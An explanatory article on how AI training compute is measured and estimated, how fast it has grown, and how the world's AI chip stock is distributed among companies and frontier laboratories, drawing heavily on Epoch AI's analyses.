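# Growth in AI compute and what it says about future AI capabilities

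## What is AI compute and how is it counted?

Compute is the calculation used to train, study or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The word also refers to the hardware that can do that calculation. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers that a computer multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern. Making and using a neural network involves a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, which anyone with the right details can count.

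The count has become one of the field's main measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of models and chips, finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. But the leading companies publish little about how much compute they use, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Some are accurate to within 20 percent, others only to within a factor of thirty.

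### Operations, parameters and tokens

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Nvidia rates its H100 AI chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is close to 1e15 (10 to the power of 15). Chips perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, counts that step as two FLOP to match the way vendors rate their chips. A source that counts it as one will report half as much compute for the same work.

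Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The amount of text in a token varies somewhat with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's new tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into a token, up from 3.17 with the old one. The same book therefore becomes about a fifth fewer tokens, and a model of a given size needs about a fifth less compute to read it.

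An AI laboratory divides its compute among final training runs, research experiments and inference, which means running the finished model to produce output. The final run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments take place before and alongside it. To decide how large its biggest model should be, for example, Meta first trained a series of small models using between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP each. Even the largest of these experiments used less than a three-thousandth of the compute of the final run. When people quote a model's "training compute", they normally mean the final run alone, excluding experiments.

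### Why training costs 6ND and a token costs 2N

A language model is mostly a stack of matrices. To process one token, the computer multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by each matrix in turn, using every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Inference consists almost entirely of repeating this computation for each new token.

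Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction. The computer compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next, then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Each matrix now takes part in two products, one that yields the correction to the matrix itself and one that carries the error back to the layer before. The backward pass thus costs about 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. For a training set of D tokens:

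Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Under these two rules, training uses 6N operations per token and inference uses 2N, so a model's total inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on.

The formula leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with the ones before it, which the model does in a step called attention. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text, regardless of the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it is small when a model is wide relative to the length of the texts it reads. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a fuller formula that includes attention, which makes up 22 percent of the total for its test model. That model has about 7.5 billion parameters outside the embedding table and reads 8,192 tokens at a time. For very large models, attention's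 share falls below 10 percent.

### One model, counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test case because Meta published nearly everything the calculation needs. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, and it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, presumably from the same formula. In its benchmark for this model, Nvidia counts 2.17e16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 9 percent higher per token, about what one would expect if the count includes attention.

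The other route ignores the model and looks at the machines. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes it as the alternative to counting operations: multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, by their rated speed, and by the fraction of that speed they really achieved. In a study of August 2024, Epoch AI puts the run at 16,000 H100s for 72 days:

16,000 chips × 72 days × 86,400 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.0e25 FLOP

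The two results differ by about 5 percent, but the inputs are round numbers, so this slightly overstates how well they agree. The copy of Meta's model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, equal to 78 days on 16,384 chips. At Meta's reported 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that would be 4.4e25 FLOP. Some of the excess probably comes from time when chips sat idle after a failure. Meta's log of interruptions has 148 entries for faulty GPUs alone.

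### Utilisation and precision

The 0.40 in that calculation is the utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the model's useful FLOP/s divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the chips. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory, other chips to finish their share, and data to cross the network. Meta got 43 percent on 8,192 GPUs and 41 percent on 16,384, then 38 percent when it moved to longer texts. Epoch says 30 to 50 percent is typical for large training runs.

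A chip's peak speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number. 8-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit ones, but the chip can process more of them per second and has less data to fetch from memory. The H100's rated speed doubles from 989 to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also work at 4 bits. Epoch doesn't adjust its count of operations for precision, so 6ND gives the same answer for a 4-bit run as for a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit run may occupy the hardware for far less time. Precision does affect the hardware method, because an analyst who guesses the wrong format multiplies by the wrong peak and is off by a factor of two before any other error.

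In practice, a training run mixes number formats. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), on 4-bit training with Huawei's chips, reports that 80 percent of the computation in a one-billion-parameter model ran at 4 bits, and that Nvidia's own 4-bit recipe keeps roughly 15 percent of the main layers at higher precision because training otherwise breaks down. Engineers then have to choose which format's peak speed to use as the denominator for utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the work of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak. The resulting figure measures training speed relative to that 16-bit peak and is not directly comparable with Meta's 41 percent.

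### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

The 6ND rule needs one change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through four of them. The other 124 do no arithmetic for that token. N in both rules therefore becomes the number of active parameters, and a model's total size is no longer a guide to its compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, tabulates the compute of open models this way. Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters with 13 billion active, took about 1.3e24 FLOP to train. The dense Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth of the parameters but took 1.7e24 FLOP, as it was trained on twice as many tokens.

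Sparse models also make the hardware method less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP with active parameters; with total parameters it would give 7e25, about twenty times too much. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s. Utilisation averaged 18 percent while the run was going, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. Crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Multiplying these figures gives 3.6e24 FLOP, close to the formula's result. But an outsider who knew the chips and the dates, and assumed the customary 40 percent utilisation, would have estimated 1e25 FLOP, about three times too much. Tao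 and colleagues explain that such models tend to run slowly because the useful arithmetic depends on the active parameters, while much of the work of storing, moving and updating the model depends on the total.

Beam also shows that training and inference are no longer clearly separate. After the main run, Reflection put the model through four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this stage consisted of generating text, as in inference, but for the purpose of training. The stage used 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million attempts. It took more than twice as many GPU-days as the main run, and calculating 6ND from the original training tokens leaves out all of it.

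### Estimating what companies do not disclose

Analysts rarely know N, D or the full details of the hardware for closed models. Epoch prefers to count operations, since that avoids guessing at utilisation, but when it can't, it estimates compute from whatever information is available. OpenAI disclosed only that training ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP.

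When even that information is missing, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that matches the closed model's scores. This assumes the closed model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curves. The method is also circular for some purposes, so Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of any study of whether compute improves scores.

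Epoch grades its entries by the width of a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at around 2e25 FLOP from second-hand reports and grades the entry "Speculative", which implies a range of 6e23 to 6e26. The grade reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may be more accurate than the grade suggests. Errors of this size matter little to a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but they make it impossible to reliably rank two closed models from the same year.

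A company's fleet mixes several kinds of chip, so analysts estimate its total compute by converting them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's on-paper 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which makes a GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, worth 2.53 H100e.

A company's compute can also be estimated from its electric power capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. It divides the power among them according to what each draws in its server, with an allowance for networking and other equipment. The mix makes a large difference because, by Epoch's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. The median estimate is 1.74 million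 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of that range reflects what Epoch sees as a one-in-ten chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building loads.

Compute can also be estimated from spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Epoch converts that total into a spending rate at the end of the year and divides it by the rental price of a GPU-hour, which gives 1.64 million GPUs. It is reassuring that this agrees with the estimate from the power method, though for the end of 2024 the spending method gives a figure about a third higher.

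Power capacity and cloud spending match less well for Anthropic. According to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, but its reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips or different accounting could each explain the gap, and outsiders cannot tell which does. Epoch also widens its error range because a rival's memo is weak evidence.

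### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100e is a unit of rated speed, meaning the arithmetic a chip could do if nothing slowed it down. In inference, chips are usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch the numbers they multiply. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured how much of a single H100's peak speed was used in inference. An audio model used 0.096 percent when requests were served one after another, and 9.95 percent when better software batched many requests together. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 3.28 percent with the same software because memory bandwidth limited it. A chip with twice the H100's arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth would count as two H100e, yet it would serve that smaller model hardly any faster.

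The unit can also understate a fleet's computing power because it compares chips at 8 bits, which leaves out the extra speed newer chips gain at 4 bits. Reflection served Beam on the same eight Blackwell GPUs in 4-bit and 16-bit formats. At equal speed for each user, the 4-bit version produced 4.2 times as many tokens per chip and kept about 99 percent of the 16-bit version's benchmark scores.

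## How fast is the compute used to train AI models growing?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly 4 to 5 times a year for more than a decade. At 5 times a year, it doubles every 5.2 months and grows about 3,000-fold in five years. The estimated rate depends on which models an analyst counts and where the series starts. There is little public evidence for the period after mid-2025.

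### From OpenAI's chart to the three eras

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which most writers cite as *AI and Compute*. It measured the compute used to train well-known models from 2012 to 2017, and later work set out to check its results. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise worked from the hardware, usually assuming 33 percent utilisation. The two methods differ by only 7 percent for AlexNet, though OpenAI claimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three. A later addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years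 until 2012. That is close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Training compute that grows tenfold a year soon becomes unaffordable. *AI and Compute*, a policy brief by Lohn and Musser (2022), priced the trend at Google's cloud rates. A model on the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the whole US gross domestic product by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, and it probably already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. By the end of 2021 the trend implied about 9e25 FLOP, more than forty times the compute of that year's largest model in Epoch AI's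 table. No model in the table passes that level until February 2025. Compute kept growing after it fell below the trend, but at about 2.3 doublings a year instead of 3.5.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 "milestone" systems, compared with OpenAI's 15 or so, and chose them mostly for citations, record results or historical importance. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months (about 4.3x a year) from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These initially used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. This third era is the least secure finding because Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye, then chose a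 statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI, which treats the 2022 paper as its own earlier work, now gives two main growth rates. For all notable models, it gives 4.4x a year since 2010, although the results table on its page for that figure lists 4.7x, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. For frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest, its *Trends in AI* dashboard gives 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

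### How analysts fit the line

All these rates come from the same procedure. The analyst takes the logarithm of each model's training compute, plots it against the publication date and finds the straight line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows each year, so compute is multiplied by 10^b annually. A slope of 0.7 means 5x a year. Analysts usually measure the uncertainty by resampling the list of models many times, randomly repeating some and omitting others, and refitting the line each time. Sevilla and colleagues did this 1,000 times and also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

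Training compute has grown steadily, but individual models vary widely around the trend. Across the 428 notable models in Epoch AI's fit since 2010, the date accounts for 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Within a few weeks in 2025, the list of notable models gained Grok 4, a language model from xAI trained with 5.0e26 FLOP, and FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind trained with 9.6e21 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 50,000 times as much compute as FGN. A trend fitted to all notable models therefore describes the middle of the field, which may not grow at the same rate as the frontier.

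### Which models, and from when

The choice of models can matter more than the sampling error. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted the same kind of line to several subsets of its database:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
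| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

A "frontier" model here is one that was among the ten largest ever when it came out. Epoch's earlier definition, based on distance from the average of nearby years, would have given a growth rate of 3.7x instead of 5.3x for the same data.

The 9.5x a year for language models is the growth rate most likely to mislead, because part of it was catching up. In 2017, language models were small compared with the largest systems for games and images. Once they reached the frontier, around the time of GPT-3, their growth slowed to about 5x a year. Projecting 9.5x forward assumes that this one-time catch-up will continue.

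A single model can also change the estimated growth rate. OpenAI's data series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of its time. Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute three years later, and concluded that growth had stalled. AlphaGo Zero therefore made growth look very fast before 2018 and very slow afterwards. When Epoch AI put AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master back into its series of frontier models, the estimated growth rate after 2018 fell from 4.2x to 3.3x.

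The amount of compute used to train AlphaGo Zero is uncertain. Epoch AI's table lists it as 6.5e20 FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's 300,000-fold ratio implies. The lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games that generated the training data, which took most of the compute. With Epoch AI's figure, the doubling time between OpenAI's first and last models is nearly six months, close to other estimates. Reinforcement learning on language models now raises the same question of whether to count the compute used to generate training data.

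The slowdown around 2018 still appears when the AlphaGo models are excluded, but its cause is uncertain. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments used far less hardware than was available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. It suggests that training runs above about 1e22 FLOP then needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. The estimated size and date of the slowdown also depend on the choice of statistical model.

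### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

To find out where the growth comes from, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each factor in the hardware method, using models since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
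| Rated speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. Multiplying their growth rates gives about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch finds when it fits total compute directly. Most of the gap comes from missing data, since the models with a known chip count aren't always those with a known run length. Among models with all three figures, the product grows 4.27x a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch leaves it out because estimates exist for only 22 models.

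The ranking of the three causes is fairly stable. If Epoch counts only the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth. If the analysis starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6x a year.

Most of this growth comes from developers spending more. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, training costs are rising 3.5x a year while compute grows 5x, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute as it did a year earlier. This is consistent with Epoch's separate finding that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

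*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cost has risen more slowly, by 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval from 2.0x to 3.1x. This is an amortised cost, which charges a training run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it uses. The estimate is hard to combine with the 5x annual growth in compute since 2020, because together they would imply that a dollar buys about twice as much compute every year, a much faster gain than the chip data show. The two series cover different years and models, which may explain much of the difference.

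### Why runs beyond nine months do not pay

The length of training runs is the component of compute growth closest to its limit. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed chip budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but it ties the laboratory to the hardware and training methods available then, whereas waiting would let it use better ones.

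The trade-off takes one line of algebra. Let G be the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and in chip performance per dollar. A run that lasts L years and ends on the fixed date has to start L years earlier, when each dollar of hardware was less useful by a factor of G to the power L. The useful work it does is therefore proportional to:

L ÷ G^L

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so G is 4.05 and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. With the same chip budget, a run twice as long would do about 26 percent less useful work by the deadline, and a run half as long would do about 18 percent less. A laboratory in a hurry therefore loses fairly little by stopping early.

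Epoch's 90 percent interval for the limit on training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts anywhere from 2x to 6x a year. At 2x the limit would be about a year, and at 6x less than six months. The calculation also assumes that progress is smooth and that developers can't add improvements to a run once it has started. Epoch makes an exception for newly bought chips, which developers can add midway, so it doesn't shorten the limit further to account for growing budgets.

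Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4x a year among 38 frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch estimates that longer runs account for about a third of compute growth since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from 4.17x to 2.7x a year.

Growth slows less if one uses the rates since 2020. Removing a factor of 1.4x from growth of 5x a year leaves about 3.6x a year, so compute would double every six and a half months instead of every five. Over three years, it would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

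Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one training run over several sites. OpenAI has already done the second. The notes on *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute.

### Does the trend still hold?

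Epoch AI tested its growth rates in 2024 by projecting forwards from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020). For December 2023, growth of 4x a year gives 4e25 FLOP and 5x gives 8e25. Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5e25. The same projection to July 2025 gives 3.7e26 at 4x and 1.2e27 at 5x. Grok 4, released that month, is estimated at 5.0e26, or growth of 4.2x a year since GPT-3. On this measure, frontier training compute was still growing in mid-2025, but at a rate nearer to 4x a year than 5x.

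There is almost no data since then to test the projection against. By October 2026 the projection from GPT-3 reaches about 2e27 FLOP at 4x a year and almost 9e27 at 5x. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and analysts appear to have published no compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The dashboard puts total growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so its 5x figure may rest on data that ends in autumn 2025. Larger runs may well have taken place, but the lack of estimates doesn't show whether growth continued or slowed.

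Even the 2025 training compute figures for closed models are rough. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, but calls the figure speculative because it relies on guesses about how much larger the model was than Anthropic's earlier ones. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, based on a comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The best-known exception to the trend is GPT-5. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier and which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e26 FLOP. The pattern was always a weak basis for a forecast, since Epoch AI's 2024 fit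 to the five flagship GPT models gave a growth rate of 10.9x a year with an interval from 4x to 63x.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift in where extra compute helped most, from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to the post-training that follows. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch suggests that $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old kind.

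OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company had while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. OpenAI's total compute use was still rising. Its estimated spending on research compute, which covers experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

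GPT-5 was an extreme example of a broader pattern. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that time. The 5x trend tracks the largest training runs, which often didn't produce the best models in this period. A forecast that used the trend to estimate the compute of the best available model would have been too high by more than a factor of ten.

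Epoch expected the gap to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further growth would then need larger runs again, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public figure for its training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

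If the compute used in the largest training runs returns to growing 5x a year, it will grow faster than the supply of chips. Longer runs would provide some of that growth, but the computing speed behind the largest run would still have to rise about 3.6x a year. The Epoch AI dashboard shows the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5x a year, so the largest run would take a larger share of new chips every year.

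## How much AI compute exists, and who uses it?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined rated speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents of that were running in data centres. These totals come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also finds that the best-known AI laboratories probably used less than half of the running chips.

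### Counting chips from revenue

Few chipmakers publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch estimates sales from their financial reports. For Nvidia, it splits the AI computing revenue reported each quarter among chip models, using what the company tells investors about its sales, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the result with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's figures instead would add roughly 0.9 million H100e to the world total, or less than 5 percent.

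Other makers' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and the likely cost of production. Its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. For most individual chips, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom. The count leaves out smaller makers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little because most of the chips are less than two years old.

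Nvidia supplies about two thirds of new AI compute. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents out of a total of 4.5 million, with Google second at 976,000.

After AI chips are sold, they have to be assembled into servers and installed before they can run. Epoch AI has no direct count of running chips, so it estimates the number from sales by assuming a delay. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. A delay of two quarters gives 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But overheating racks delayed many Blackwell installations by months in early 2025, so a single assumed delay won't fit every quarter.

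### How the stock can grow faster than sales

Epoch estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, while the amount of new compute added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. For the quarterly additions since 2024 it gives a growth rate of 2.5x a year. These rates are compatible because a stock that has just been through a boom keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose an industry starts from nothing, sells 1 million chips in its first year and 5 million in its second, and then increases sales by 2.5x every year:

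| Year | Chips added (millions) | Growth in additions | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 5 | 5x | 6 | 6x |
| 3 | 12.5 | 2.5x | 18.5 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 31.3 | 2.5x | 49.8 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 78.1 | 2.5x | 127.9 | 2.6x |

In year 3 the industry adds 12.5 million chips to a stock of 6 million, so the stock more than triples even though sales grew only 2.5x. As the stock gets larger, its growth falls toward 2.5x.

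The real figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.3 million H100e for 2023. The world stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, a gain of about 13 million. If annual sales grew 2.7x that year, they were about 5 million in 2024. Even if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock should slow from 3x in 2025 to about 2.7x in 2026.

Epoch AI sees some sign in the data since 2024 that sales growth is slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by July 2026. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and equal to a tenth of all the AI compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

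If sales kept growing at 2.5x a year after the last quarter of 2025, they would have come to about 22 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026. Total sales would then have reached about 42 million H100e by the end of September, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. This is a projection, but Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x over the same year, according to an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

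### Who owns the chips

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of it at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was TPUs. Meta had roughly a tenth of the total. All of these companies except Meta rent computers to others through large cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies like these.

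Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI later used customs records to study where chips are, regardless of who owns them. It found that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Smuggling probably explains little of the difference between the 5 and 10 percent figures for China. Trade data in Epoch's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that would buy about 120,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the world stock.

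### Five laboratories' fleets

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e.

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, but its computing power quadrupled because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. By Epoch AI's specifications, a megawatt of A100s, the generation before the H100, supports about 340 H100e, half as many as a megawatt of H100s. As OpenAI added newer chips, its fleet went from about 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to 640 a year later and 920 at the end of 2025. The early figures are less precise because OpenAI rounded its power to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The 0.2 gigawatts it reported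 could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and its power could have grown by 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024.

Epoch's estimates for five laboratories, published in September 2026, cover all the compute they use for research, training and inference:

| Laboratory | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 4.5x |
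| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.0x |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38 percent of the compute running worldwide if installation takes one quarter, and 51 percent if it takes two. Assuming a one-quarter delay, their share was up from about 29 percent a year earlier.

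The figure for Google DeepMind depends heavily on guesswork, because Google doesn't disclose how much of its fleet the laboratory uses. Epoch assumes that 3.42 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes companies that pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch guesses that DeepMind and its models account for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

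3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The 35 percent figure could be anywhere from 20 to 61 percent, and the 57 percent figure anywhere from 40 to 81 percent. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40 percent of Google's compute. Including the compute used to serve Gemini to consumers could bring DeepMind's share above half of Google's total, which would leave almost nothing for Google's other internal uses. DeepMind may therefore have had more compute than OpenAI, but the data are too uncertain to determine which had more.

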